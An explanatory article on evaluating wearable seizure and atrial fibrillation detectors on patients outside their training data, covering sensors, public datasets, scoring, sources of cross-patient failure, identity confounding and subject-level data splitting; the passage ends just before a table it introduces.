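# Testing wearable seizure and atrial fibrillation detectors on patients they have not seen

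## What wearable detectors of seizures and atrial fibrillation do

A seizure is a temporary disturbance of the brain's electrical activity, and atrial fibrillation (AF) is a disorder of the heart's rhythm. A wearable detector for either consists of a small sensor on the body and a program that analyses the sensor's signal. The program divides the signal into windows of a fixed length, from a few seconds to a few minutes, and classifies each window by whether it appears to contain the event. When enough neighbouring windows do, the device raises an alarm or adds an entry to a log for the doctor.

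Epilepsy, the disorder of recurrent seizures, and atrial fibrillation (AF) are both common, and people who have them often cannot say when an episode happened. *Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50 million people have epilepsy. Outside hospital, doctors mostly rely on patients' seizure diaries, which capture fewer than half of seizures according to *SeizeIT2* (Bhagubai, Chatzichristos and colleagues, 2025), a paper that released a large public set of wearable recordings. *FOUND-AF* (Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 33 million AF cases. AF raises the risk of stroke and heart failure, and because many episodes cause no symptoms, a stroke can be the first sign.

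### The signals and the conditions

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. These differences are a few tens of microvolts and arise when large groups of neurons fire in synchrony. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the much larger voltage that the heart muscle produces at every beat.

During a seizure, neurons in some or all of the brain become abnormally active. Neurologists classify seizures by where this activity begins. A focal seizure starts in a network within one hemisphere, while a generalized seizure involves networks in both hemispheres almost at once. The signs depend on the regions involved. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the body stiffens and then jerks rhythmically. In *Detecting Tonic-Clonic Seizures in Multimodal Biosignal Data From Wearables*, the convulsions of 21 such seizures lasted 64 seconds on average. A focal seizure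 can be as mild as an odd sensation, a lapse of awareness or fumbling with the hands. Some focal seizures spread to the other hemisphere and become tonic-clonic.

Bhagubai and colleagues recorded 886 focal seizures. In 317 the patient stayed aware, in 393 awareness was impaired, and only 55 went on to become tonic-clonic. The seizures lasted 58 seconds on average, ranging from 3 seconds to 16 minutes. Some focal seizures don't show up in the EEG. In *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection*, only 176 of 221 seizures (80%) changed the full scalp EEG. Specialists identified the rest with the help of video, and a detector that uses EEG alone has little chance of finding those.

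In a normal heartbeat, the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, contract first and produce a small bump on the ECG called the P wave. The ventricles, which do the main pumping, contract next and produce a tall spike whose tip is the R peak. The time from one R peak to the next is the RR interval. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P wave disappears. Impulses also reach the ventricles at irregular times, so the RR intervals vary without any pattern. AF that comes and goes by itself is called paroxysmal, and a ten-second ECG at the doctor's office will usually miss it.

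### The devices

Hospitals investigate seizures with several days of video and scalp EEG. The usual tool for AF is a Holter monitor, a portable recorder with adhesive chest electrodes that the patient carries for a day or more. Wearables capture less of the signal, but they are more comfortable and patients can wear them for longer.

Behind-the-ear EEG is closest to the hospital method. The Sensor Dot, used in the SeizeIT2 study, weighs 6.3 grams and runs for about 24 hours. Each patient wore two, one on the upper back with wires to electrodes behind the ears and one on the chest. The chest device recorded the ECG and, through two more electrodes on the left shoulder, muscle activity (the electromyogram, or EMG). Both devices measured movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes.

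Wristbands detect seizures by their effects on the rest of the body because they cannot record EEG. *Intra- and Inter-Subject Perspectives on the Detection of Focal Onset Motor Seizures* studied patients who wore one such device, the Empatica E4, in epilepsy units in London and Freiburg. Its accelerometer registers jerking, and its electrodes measure skin conductance, which rises because seizures cause sweating. The pulse often speeds up or becomes irregular during a seizure, and an optical sensor tracks it by shining light into the skin (photoplethysmography, or PPG).

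Wearable seizure detection works best for convulsions. According to *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device* (2026), wearables for focal seizures mainly target those with major movement or require an implant under the scalp. A detector limited to tonic-clonic seizures would have targeted 55 of the 886 seizures in SeizeIT2.

For AF, an adhesive chest patch records an ECG between one pair of electrodes for days at a time. A chest strap holds its electrodes in an elastic band, and many straps transmit only the beat times, which give RR intervals but not the P wave. Smartwatches monitor the pulse in the background with PPG, and some also record a short ECG when the wearer touches the watch with the other hand. PPG does not show the P wave either, so background monitoring on a watch relies only on an irregular pulse, which can have causes other than AF.

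### From signal to alarm

Bhagubai and colleagues published two baseline detectors with their data. The simpler one, which uses only the behind-the-ear EEG, goes through these steps:

1. A filter keeps the frequencies between 1 and 25 Hz. This removes slow drift, mains hum and part of the noise from muscles.
2. The program cuts the signal into 2-second windows that overlap by half, so a new window starts every second. It throws out windows whose amplitude (root mean square) is below 13 or above 150 microvolts, levels that suggest a bad contact or movement more than a brain.
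3. A classifier turns 42 numerical features of each window into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier here is a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two classes of labelled examples.
4. A threshold converts the score into a yes or no. The default is 0.5.
5. A smoothing rule looks at 10 seconds at a time and keeps a detection only if at least 8 one-second segments came out as seizure.
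6. Whatever survives becomes an alarm.

The smoothing rule suppresses the isolated false detections that a cough or a clenched jaw produces. It also prevents the 3-second seizure in the dataset from triggering an alarm, unless the classifier wrongly flags several seconds around it. The threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since a lower value finds more seizures but raises more false alarms.

Detectors differ most in their classifiers. The second baseline, ChronoNet, is a neural network that takes the filtered signal as input, with no hand-made features. *SeizFt* (Al-Hussaini and Mitchell, 2023) instead trains an ensemble of decision trees on features such as the power of slow brain waves and the spread of the signal's values. It won a 2023 seizure detection challenge, ahead of neural networks.

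An AF detector follows the same basic steps. In the benchmark by Taleshinosrati and colleagues, a filter keeps 0.5 to 30 Hz and the program cuts 10-second windows, one starting every 5 seconds. The window is longer because irregularity only shows across several beats, and ten seconds holds about ten beats at a resting heart rate. Older detectors then locate the R peaks and compute how much the RR intervals vary. This takes little computation and is easy to explain to a cardiologist, but it fails when noise hides the peaks or adds spurious ones, which happens often when the wearer moves. Taleshinosrati and colleagues instead passed each window through a foundation model, a large network already trained on many ECGs, and gave the output to a small classifier that decides between AF and normal rhythm.

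### Training, validation and test sets

A detector learns from recordings in which specialists have marked the events. Developers divide these recordings into three sets. They use the training set to fit the classifier's internal parameters and the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as the threshold or the window length. They use the test set only at the end, to produce the score they publish. If they keep adjusting the detector until the test score looks good, the test set becomes a second validation set, and the score will overstate the detector's performance.

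Research groups name their data splits differently. Temple University Hospital divides its *TUH EEG Seizure Corpus* into training (578 patients), development (53), which is another word for validation, and blind evaluation (43), and tells users never to optimise parameters on the last. Bhagubai and colleagues trained on 96 of their 125 patients and reported baseline scores on the other 29, as one would on a test set, but called those 29 the validation set. The organisers' page, *SeizeIT2 Dataset*, describes a separate private test set for a public challenge. Readers therefore have to check whether a "validation score" in this field comes from data that influenced the design.

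### The basic scores

Suppose one patient wears a seizure detector for ten days and has ten seizures of one minute each. Ten-second windows without overlap give 86,400 windows, of which 60 contain seizure. Say the detector does this (the numbers are invented):

| | Seizure in window | No seizure in window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the window | 45 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 225 |
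| Detector passes over the window | 15 (false negatives) | 86,160 (true negatives) | 86,175 |
| Total | 60 | 86,340 | 86,400 |

Sensitivity is the share of seizure windows that the detector flags, here 45 / 60, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-seizure windows that it does not flag, 86,160 / 86,340, or 99.8%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are seizure windows, 45 / 225, or 20%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, 2 × 0.75 × 0.20 / (0.75 + 0.20), or 0.32. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so F1 is high only when both sensitivity and precision are high.

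The false alarms per day metric counts a run of adjacent false windows as one alarm. If the 180 false windows here form 60 separate runs, the patient gets 60 false alarms in ten days, or 6 a day. This number probably matters more to the wearer than any of the others.

Four out of five flagged windows are wrong in this example, although the specificity looks excellent. A detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% of all windows, slightly more than this one. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating seizure detectors, leaves out specificity and overall accuracy for this reason. Seizures are about as rare in SeizeIT2 as in this invented example. At 58 seconds each, its 886 seizures fill about 14 of its 11,640 hours.

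Each of these scores is calculated at a single threshold, so some researchers report the area under a curve covering all thresholds. That can mislead too. ChronoNet beat the support vector machine on every area measure that Bhagubai and colleagues computed, but they judged the support vector machine to have the more suitable balance of sensitivity and false alarms because it could reach a higher sensitivity.

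### The public datasets

Much of the research on these detectors uses the ten datasets below. A dash marks AF datasets that researchers usually count by recording.

| Dataset | Signal | Patients | Amount | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | Scalp EEG | 22, plus one case added later | 982 h, 198 seizures | Children's hospital |
| Siena | Scalp EEG | 14 | 128 h, 47 seizures | Hospital, mostly in bed |
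| TUH Seizure Corpus | Scalp EEG | 674 | 1,475 h, 2,664 seizures | Hospital |
| SeizeIT1 | Scalp and behind-the-ear EEG, ECG | 42 | 4,211 h, 182 seizures | Hospital |
| SeizeIT2 | Behind-the-ear EEG, ECG, EMG, movement | 125 | 11,640 h, 886 seizures | Worn device, in five hospitals |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | Two-channel ECG | 47 | 48 half-hour recordings | Portable recorder, in- and outpatients |
| AFDB | Two-channel ECG | – | 25 ten-hour recordings, 23 with signals | Portable recorder |
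| LTAFDB | Two-channel ECG | – | 84 recordings, mostly 24–25 h | Holter monitor |
| CinC2017 | Single-lead ECG | – | 5,777 short recordings | Handheld recorder |
| CPSC2021 | Two-lead ECG | – | 1,424 recordings of varying length | Portable recorder |

Only one of the five EEG datasets comes from a worn device. For SeizeIT1, staff placed extra electrodes behind the ear but connected them to hospital equipment, so the electrode positions match a wearable's but the electronics do not. Hospital conditions are also unusual. The children in CHB-MIT had come off their anti-seizure medication so that doctors could observe their seizures (Guttag, 2010, *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*). The adults in the Siena recordings were told to stay in bed as much as possible (Detti, 2020, *Siena Scalp EEG Database*). The public SeizeIT2 data include only patients with focal epilepsy who had at least one seizure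 on the ward, although the wider project also recorded people at home.

The ECG datasets are also selective. Moody and Mark chose 25 of the 48 recordings in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (2005) because they contained uncommon arrhythmias, and they warn against estimating prevalence from the full set. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database* (2000) (AFDB) and *Long Term AF Database* (2008) (LTAFDB) contain only people who have AF. The CinC2017 count in the table covers only the recordings left after Taleshinosrati and colleagues dropped those with another abnormal rhythm or too much noise, both of which are common in recordings from a watch.

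Published counts for the same dataset differ, so two papers that name it may have tested on different data. *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection* reports 221 seizures in 5,284 hours for SeizeIT1, while Dan and colleagues list 182 in 4,211 hours. Dan and colleagues counted 4,029 seizures in the TUH corpus in 2024, but the April 2026 release, which followed a fresh round of annotation, has 2,664. The number of recordings or cases can also exceed the number of people. Two of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia recordings come from one person, and two of the CHB-MIT cases are the same girl, recorded a year and a half apart.

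Someone who buys a watch or leaves a clinic with a Sensor Dot has supplied none of the detector's training data. Their seizures may begin in a different part of the brain from those in the training data, or their P waves may be faint even without atrial fibrillation. In *EEG-Bench*, Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) describe EEG as noisy and highly variable across people and hardware, and they test every model on patients outside its training data. Many published scores come from easier tests. The cross-patient gap is the difference between a detector's score on the patients in its training data and its score on new patients. A buyer or doctor needs to know how large this gap is before trusting the alarm.

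## Why a detector can fail on a patient it has not seen

Each window of signal x has a label y, which is 1 if the window contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. The windows and labels of patient i follow a joint probability distribution P_i(x, y). Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, a survey of deep-learning methods for EEG, and stress that the training patients already differ from one another. A detector therefore learns from a mixture of different distributions, which may not include the new patient's.

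### Three ways in which patients differ

The distribution P_i(x, y) equals both P_i(x) · P_i(y | x) and P_i(y) · P_i(x | y), where the bar means "given". Patients can differ in any of these factors, and the harm to a detector depends on which factors differ.

In a signal shift, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, P_i(x) differs between patients while the rule that links a window to its label, P(y | x), stays the same. In EEG, skull thickness and resting rhythms vary from person to person. The rhythm at the back of the head in a relaxed person with closed eyes usually runs at 8 to 12 Hz in adults but averages 6.8 Hz at age two or three (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025, *Seminar in Epileptology*). Sedatives such as benzodiazepines, which some people with epilepsy take, add fast activity across the whole scalp. *BioFormer* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows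 two people whose EEGs have the same label and a similar overall spectrum but differ widely in strength at 10 Hz.

The shape of the heartbeat on an ECG can also change with exercise. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital exercise tests of 1,651 adults. The average heart rate rose from 85 beats per minute at rest to 136 at peak effort, and in the patient shown, the P waves grew while the R peaks shrank. Someone who cycles to work therefore produces windows that a training set of resting patients lacks. A classifier learns the right rule only for windows like those it was trained on, and its output on other windows is close to a guess.

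In a prevalence shift, P_i(y) differs while the event and the background each look the same as before. Take the invented seizure patient from the earlier example, with ten seizures in ten days and a precision of 20%. With one seizure in ten days, and the same sensitivity and specificity, precision falls to about 2.4%. For AF, suppose that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a patient who is in AF half the time, 95% of the flagged windows are right. In a patient who is in AF 1% of the time, 16% are. Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong:

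P_i(1 | x) / P_i(0 | x) = [P(x | 1) / P(x | 0)] × [P_i(1) / P_i(0)]

The first bracket is the evidence in the window, and the second is the patient's odds of having the event at any moment. A prevalence shift multiplies only the second bracket, by the same factor for every window. The detector still ranks the windows in the right order, so a new threshold recovers most of the lost performance.

An appearance shift is worse. The event itself looks different, so P_i(x | 1) differs. One patient's seizures may start as a regular 6 Hz rhythm over one temple and another's as irregular slow waves over half the head. AF usually makes the heartbeat irregular, but the beats stay regular in a patient whose pacemaker drives the ventricles. The detector's scores then rank windows in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Two patients can even produce nearly identical windows with opposite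 labels, as when a run of 6 Hz waves over the temple is a seizure in one and harmless drowsiness in the other.

### Why focal seizures look different in each person

Much of the variation comes from where the seizure starts. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues describe Ebersole and Pacia's 1995 classification of seizures from the temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. Seizures from the hippocampus, deep inside the lobe, tend to produce a regular 5 to 9 Hz rhythm at the lowest temporal electrodes for at least five seconds. Those from the lobe's outer surface tend to produce irregular 2 to 5 Hz waves over one hemisphere, or a diffuse change with no clear side. Specialists agree less about where seizures from other lobes start. In up to 22% of patients with focal epilepsy, the scalp pattern looks generalized.

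The starting rhythm varies even among people whose seizures begin in the same lobe. *Multiple ictal onset patterns underlie seizure generation in seizure-free patients* covers 66 scalp-recorded seizures from people who had surgery for temporal lobe epilepsy. The first obvious rhythm was between 5 and 13 Hz in 57.6% of seizures, between 2 and 4 Hz in 28.8%, and at 14 Hz or above in 3.0%. The rest gave no useful information about location. A detector trained to look for the most common rhythm would have done poorly at the start of about four in ten of these seizures.

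A seizure's spread matters because scalp electrodes pick up activity only when enough of the brain's surface takes part. Frontal lobe seizures often show up on the scalp late and over a wide area. *Epileptic arousals* compared recordings from inside the skull with scalp EEG during brief night-time seizures. The seizures that showed on the scalp had reached a median of 9 brain regions, against 3 for those that didn't.

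Seizures last from seconds to many minutes, and the lower limit is partly a convention. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society generally requires at least 10 seconds of EEG activity to call it a seizure, although experts think that shorter bursts of the same kind arise in the same way. A seven-second burst may therefore be labeled a seizure in one dataset but not in another.

*Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants* (Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues, 2024) lists several harmless patterns that can also resemble a seizure. Wicket spikes are runs of sharp, arch-shaped waves over the temples. They appeared in about 1% of patients or fewer in two large series of routine EEGs, but in 15% of 1,163 patients monitored at one centre for one to eight days. Wearables also record for days, so they are likely to pick up many of them. A rarer pattern, mostly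 in people over 50, runs at 4 to 7 Hz and can last over a minute.

Neurologists tell these patterns from seizures mainly by how they develop. A seizure changes in frequency, shape or location as it goes on, while most harmless patterns repeat the same wave in the same place. Bhagubai and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 2-second windows, which are too short to show such a change, and its smoothing rule doesn't check for one.

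One patient's seizures, by contrast, mostly resemble each other. *Morphological Description of Frontal EEG Interictal and Ictal Discharges* found a constant site of onset and a constant pattern over time in a cohort of 175 adults. In *Anatomo‐Electro‐Clinical Features of Parietal Lobe Epilepsy*, though, 23.4% of patients had more than one seizure pattern on scalp EEG. Still, a detector usually learns much less from twenty seizures in one person than from one seizure in each of twenty people.

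### Why atrial fibrillation carries over better

Nearly all patients with AF have irregular RR intervals, whatever the shape of their heartbeat, but patients with focal epilepsy share no such sign. A detector that uses only RR intervals discards the height and shape of the waves, so it is unaffected by most of the signal shift. It can still fail, as these invented sequences show. The last column gives the irregularity of each sequence, measured as the population standard deviation divided by the mean.

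| Rhythm | Six RR intervals (milliseconds) | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800, 820, 790, 810, 805, 795 | 1% |
| AF | 620, 910, 540, 780, 700, 1,050 | 22% |
| Normal with frequent ectopic beats | 800, 500, 1,100, 800, 500, 1,100 | 31% |
| AF with a pacemaker driving the ventricles | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0% |

An ectopic beat starts in the wrong place in the heart and comes too early, usually with a pause after it. Many people have a few a day and some have thousands. On this crude measure, the person with ectopic beats looks more irregular than the one with AF. A better feature would capture the repeating sequence, but ectopic beats don't always come in a regular pattern.

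A detector can also fail on a patient with atrial flutter, in which the atria beat in a fast, regular circuit, typically about 300 times a minute. The ventricles often follow every second or every fourth beat, which gives a steady pulse of 150 or 75. An interval-based detector misses this because the intervals are regular, though a doctor would want to know about it because flutter also raises the risk of stroke. When the ratio of atrial to ventricular beats keeps changing, the pulse becomes irregular and the same detector reports AF. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on how the dataset's annotators labelled flutter.

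Looking for the P wave settles some of these cases, but P waves are small and in some people barely rise above the baseline. If such a person's heartbeat also speeds up and slows down with breathing, as it does in many healthy young people, both signs of AF seem to be present. Noise can also mimic both signs. AF detection therefore has a large advantage over seizure detection when the signal is clean and the person has no other rhythm problem. The advantage is smaller for older patients with several heart conditions, who are also the people most likely to have AF.

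### How a network can learn who the patient is

EEG and ECG recordings differ enough between people to identify them with good accuracy. The power of an EEG falls as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to 1/f, and the slope and height of that curve vary from person to person. In *EEG fingerprinting*, Demuru and Fraschini (2020) measured both at 64 scalp electrodes in about 100 people at rest. Using only the height, from recordings made with eyes closed, they verified identity with an equal error rate of 5.7%, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Each person's data came from a single session.

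In *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, Scagnetto (2026) trained a network on ten-second, 12-lead hospital ECGs and tested it on about 20,000 people outside the training set. Given one recording, the network ranked the right person first 81.2% of the time, even though each patient's recordings were at least 30 days apart.

Some of this apparent identity comes from the recording session. When Thiebaud and colleagues fed eight ECG leads into one network, the equal error rate was 1.7% within a session and 16.4% between sessions recorded a median of 346 days apart. When they trained a separate network for each lead and averaged the results, the rate between sessions was 5.6%. They suspect that the joint network had learned how the electrodes were placed in each session.

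Identity does harm when it predicts the label. Suppose that a training set has four patients, two who are in AF all the time and two who never are, and that AF has no effect on the height of the R peak (the numbers are invented):

| Patient | Used in training | True rhythm | Average R peak | Answer from the rule "below 0.95 mV means AF" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | AF | 0.6 mV | AF |
| B | Yes | AF | 0.7 mV | AF |
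| C | Yes | Normal | 1.2 mV | Normal |
| D | Yes | Normal | 1.3 mV | Normal |
| E | No | AF | 1.4 mV | Normal |
| F | No | Normal | 0.5 mV | AF |

If each patient's windows stay close to that patient's average, the rule is right on every window from A to D, including windows the developers kept out of training. It is wrong on every window from E and F, and over many new patients it would do no better than chance. Another month of recording from A to D would add thousands of windows that all confirm the rule.

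An irrelevant feature is less likely to separate AF patients from normal patients by chance when there are more patients. With two patients in each group, it separates them perfectly one time in three, and with ten in each group, about once in 92,000 times. If a detector used 42 independent irrelevant features and was trained on two patients from each group, an average of 14 of those features would separate the groups perfectly.

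Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this problem identity confounding and devised a test for it. They shuffle the diagnoses between people but keep all of one person's recordings under the same label. Shuffling breaks any link between disease and signal, so a classifier can beat chance only by recognising people. They applied the test to smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, with recordings of each person in both the training and test sets. The classifier reached an area under the curve of about 0.95 with shuffled labels, where 0.5 is chance, and did no better with the true labels. The effect weakened as they added participants.

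Many AF datasets mix people who are always in AF with people who never are, so a detector can learn to recognise the patient instead of the rhythm. This shortcut is less useful on seizure data, where each patient usually has both seizure and non-seizure windows. Li and colleagues conclude that knowing who the patient is doesn't reveal the label. That seems slightly too strong, because if one patient supplies a third of all the seizure windows, recognising that patient improves the odds of guessing correctly. A large network can also learn a separate rule for each training patient, such as 6 Hz activity on the left for one and slow waves for another, and these rules may not fit anyone else.

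Some evidence suggests that identity makes the label harder to read even when each person has both labels. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, tested three EEG foundation models on four small datasets, none of which concerned seizures. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, further training on the task increased the share of the model's internal variation that identity explained, by 10 to 63 percentage points. In the datasets where the label changed within a person, such as rest against mental arithmetic, removing the directions that encoded identity made the label easier to read by 6 to 12 points. The gain may differ for seizures, but seizure labels also change within a person.

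### Why more hours cannot replace more patients

A simple model shows how much a developer can learn from a given set of test patients. Let the detector's score on patient i be

score_i = μ + a_i + e_i

Here μ is the mean score over all the patients who might use the detector. The patient effect a_i is how much easier or harder patient i is than average, with standard deviation σ_a across patients. The noise e_i comes from having recorded only part of the patient's life. If σ_e is the noise in one hour, h hours bring its variance down to σ_e² / h. With N patients, the average score estimates μ with variance

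σ_a² / N + σ_e² / (N · h)

Only the second term contains h. Suppose that σ_a is 20 points on a 100-point scale and σ_e is 40 points. The typical error of the average is then:

| Patients | Hours each | Total hours | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 2.8 |

Recording the same ten people for a hundred times as many hours reduces the error from 8.9 to 6.4 points, and more hours can never reduce it below 6.3. Spreading the same 400 hours over 100 people instead of ten cuts the error by more than half. Under these assumptions, the error in estimating μ from the 22 patients in CHB-MIT is at least 4.3 points, however long the recordings. The model also overstates the benefit of long recordings because it treats hours as independent, while seizures cluster and one night resembles the next. Confidence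 intervals for a published score also need to be based on the number of patients.

Testing more patients gives a better estimate of μ but does not reduce σ_a, the spread in scores between patients. Even if μ were known exactly, a new user's score would still typically lie about 20 points above or below it.

Much the same holds for training. Extra hours from a known patient refine what the detector has learned about that patient, while a new patient may supply a kind of seizure that it has never processed. Chaibub Neto and colleagues make this point in reply to researchers who attribute poor results on new people to under-fitting, meaning that the classifier has not captured the pattern. They argue that training on more subjects helps with under-fitting too.

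### When more training data cannot help

A detector may score badly on a new patient because it has overfitted, meaning its rule depends on peculiarities of the training patients. The resulting difference between its performance on training patients and on new ones is the cross-patient gap. Training on more patients can narrow this gap.

Other patients score badly because their seizures barely show at the electrodes they wear. For them P_i(x | 1) is almost the same as P_i(x | 0), so no classifier can separate the two well. *Lateralization discordance between stereo EEG and scalp EEG in temporal epilepsy* cites a study that recorded 27 patients from inside the skull and on the scalp at the same time. The scalp EEG captured 100 of their 172 seizures. For what appears to be the same sample, *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* reports that scalp EEG detected only a third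 of the seizures that caused no symptoms or left awareness intact.

Wearables have fewer electrodes, which makes this worse. According to *Seizure Detection Devices*, Vandecasteele and colleagues tested human readers and software on behind-the-ear EEG from 54 patients with focal epilepsy:

| Who or what looked for seizures | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 65.7% | – |
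| Detector trained on other patients | 64.1% | 2.8 |
| Detector trained on the patient's own data | 69.1% | 0.49 |

Training on the patient's own recordings cut false alarms to about a sixth but found only five more seizures in every hundred. This is probably because many false alarms came from unfamiliar background activity, which a detector can learn, while most of the missed seizures left too little trace in the signal. Weak traces may also be why none of the leading algorithms works for some patients.

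Developers can often tell the two problems apart. Overfitting is an unlikely cause if the detector still misses a patient's seizures after training on that patient's earlier ones, and a specialist who sees only the worn channels misses them too. Neither check is conclusive, and software sometimes detects seizures that a specialist overlooks. Adding such patients to the training set could even make the detector worse. Their seizure windows look like ordinary background, so the network can fit those labels only by using something else, such as the patient's identity.

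These patients need a different sensor or a different position for it. *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection* recommends combining a channel on the side of the head where the seizures start with one that runs across the head. The patient with AF and a pacemaker has a similar problem. A watch that measures only the pulse will record a regular beat, and training it on more patients will not change that, but an ECG may still show that the P waves are missing.

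## Dividing the data by patient

To measure the cross-patient gap, a developer needs test patients who supplied no training data. The safe way to get them is to divide the people first and cut the recordings into windows afterwards:

1. List the people. Files and case numbers are a poor guide, because one person can have several of each.
2. Assign every person to the training, validation or test set. Chance should decide, but within groups, so that each set gets some patients with AF and some without, or some children and some adults.
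3. Cut the recordings into windows. Each window goes wherever its patient went.
4. Work out everything that depends on the data, such as scaling constants, the choice of features and the alarm threshold, from the training and validation patients alone.
5. Run the finished detector on the test patients once.

Many researchers cut the recordings into windows first and then assign the windows at random to the training and test sets. A 58-second seizure, the average length in SeizeIT2, yields 57 two-second windows if a new window starts every second. If 80% of all windows go to training, about 46 of these end up in the training set and 11 in the test set, so the detector is tested on a seizure after training on most of it. It has also learned what the rest of that patient's EEG looks like.

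A single division into three sets works when there are plenty of patients. Suppose again that scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average score for the 43 people in the TUH corpus's evaluation set then has a typical error of at least about 3 points. In a dataset of 14 people, a fifth held out for testing is only three people. The typical error is then at least 11.5 points, and the result depends mostly on which three people are chosen.

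### Cross-validation, plain and nested

Cross-validation suits small datasets because it uses every person's data for both training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation by subject, the developer divides the people into k groups and trains k detectors, each on all but one group, then tests each detector on the group left out. Every person is a test patient exactly once. If each group is a single person, the method is called leave-one-subject-out.

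Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation trains each detector on all patients but one, so these detectors most closely resemble the one the developer will eventually release. It takes one training run per patient, and the scores for individual patients are rough. A patient with two seizures can only have a sensitivity of 0, 50 or 100%, and sensitivity can't be calculated for a patient with none. Dividing the patients into ten groups and holding out one group at a time takes only ten runs, and each group's score is steadier than a single patient's.

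Neither method has a validation set, yet something has to determine when to stop training a network or where to put the threshold. Nested cross-validation adds one. An outer loop sets aside the test people, and an inner loop repeatedly divides everyone else into training and validation people. The number of training runs multiplies. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, recommend a scheme for each size of dataset, which would work out as follows for three of the seizure datasets:

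| People in dataset | Held out for testing | Held out for validation | Example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | One person at a time | One person at a time | Siena (14) | 14 × 13 = 182 |
| 21 to 50 | One person at a time | A tenth of the rest | SeizeIT1 (42) | 42 × 10 = 420 |
| More than 50 | A tenth at a time | A tenth of the rest | SeizeIT2 (125) | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation only if the validation patients are used to choose settings. A developer who fixes every setting in advance, including the number of training rounds, can use plain cross-validation by subject and lose nothing. A hundred runs may be infeasible for a large foundation model, and one fixed division is then reasonable, provided that the test set has many patients.

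### How much a window-level split adds to a seizure score

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect directly. They used the Siena dataset of hospital scalp EEG from 14 adults and a network that another group had published in 2021 after testing it with a window-level split. They reused the network unchanged, without tuning it, and trained it for 70 rounds. Its input was a 1.5-second spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The 47 seizures filled 47 minutes and 21 seconds, and they added the same amount of non-seizure signal from the start of each patient's recordings, so guessing would be right half the time.

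The network classified 79.1% of test windows correctly with a window-level split (confidence interval 78.8 to 79.4%) and 65.1% with a subject-level split (61.3 to 69.1%). Guessing would get 50% right, so about half of the network's apparent advantage over chance disappeared with the subject-level split. The confidence interval was 0.6 points wide with the window-level split and 7.8 points wide with the subject-level split, so splitting by window also hid how much the result varies from one group of patients to another.

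The same paper reports a larger drop for a second published network, which was tested on distinguishing 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It scored 99.8% with a window-level split and 53.0% with a subject-level split, which is indistinguishable from chance. A network can succeed at that task by recognising the person, since each person has one diagnosis. Recognising the person helps little with detecting seizures, so the 14-point loss on the Siena data probably has two other causes. The seizure network may have learned a separate rule for each patient, and many test windows came from the same seizures as training windows.

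The seizure experiment used only about 95 minutes of signal, and accuracy on balanced data does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise in a full day. Eight of the ten authors worked for a company that develops diagnostic aids for neurodegenerative disease, and that company paid for the study. The comparison is simple, though, and the authors published their code.

Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify a disorder, and found that 17 clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Only five of the 22 papers on seizures did so. The other papers are not all wrong, because the reviewers counted a paper as window-level if it trained a separate model for each patient, which can be sensible, or if it described cutting up the recordings but never mentioned dividing them by person. For predicting seizures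 before they start, a review by Shafiezadeh (2024) found 21 articles that tested on new patients, about 4% of the published work.

### Stopping the training on the test patients

A subject-level split can still leak. Del Pup and colleagues trained over 100,000 networks to find out how much, although none detected seizures. The three tasks were to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people (81 people), to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people (88 people), and to recognise which fist a person was moving or imagining moving (106 people). The recordings had 19 to 64 channels, far more than a wearable has.

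The leak they studied comes from early stopping. A network that trains for too long starts to memorise its training data, so developers track its score on held-out people, stop when the score no longer improves, and go back to the best version. In plain cross-validation, many developers use the test people for this, then publish the score of whichever version happened to do best on them.

Del Pup and colleagues ran leave-one-subject-out cross-validation with and without nesting. The scores below are median balanced accuracies in percent, which weight each class equally. The nested scores are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

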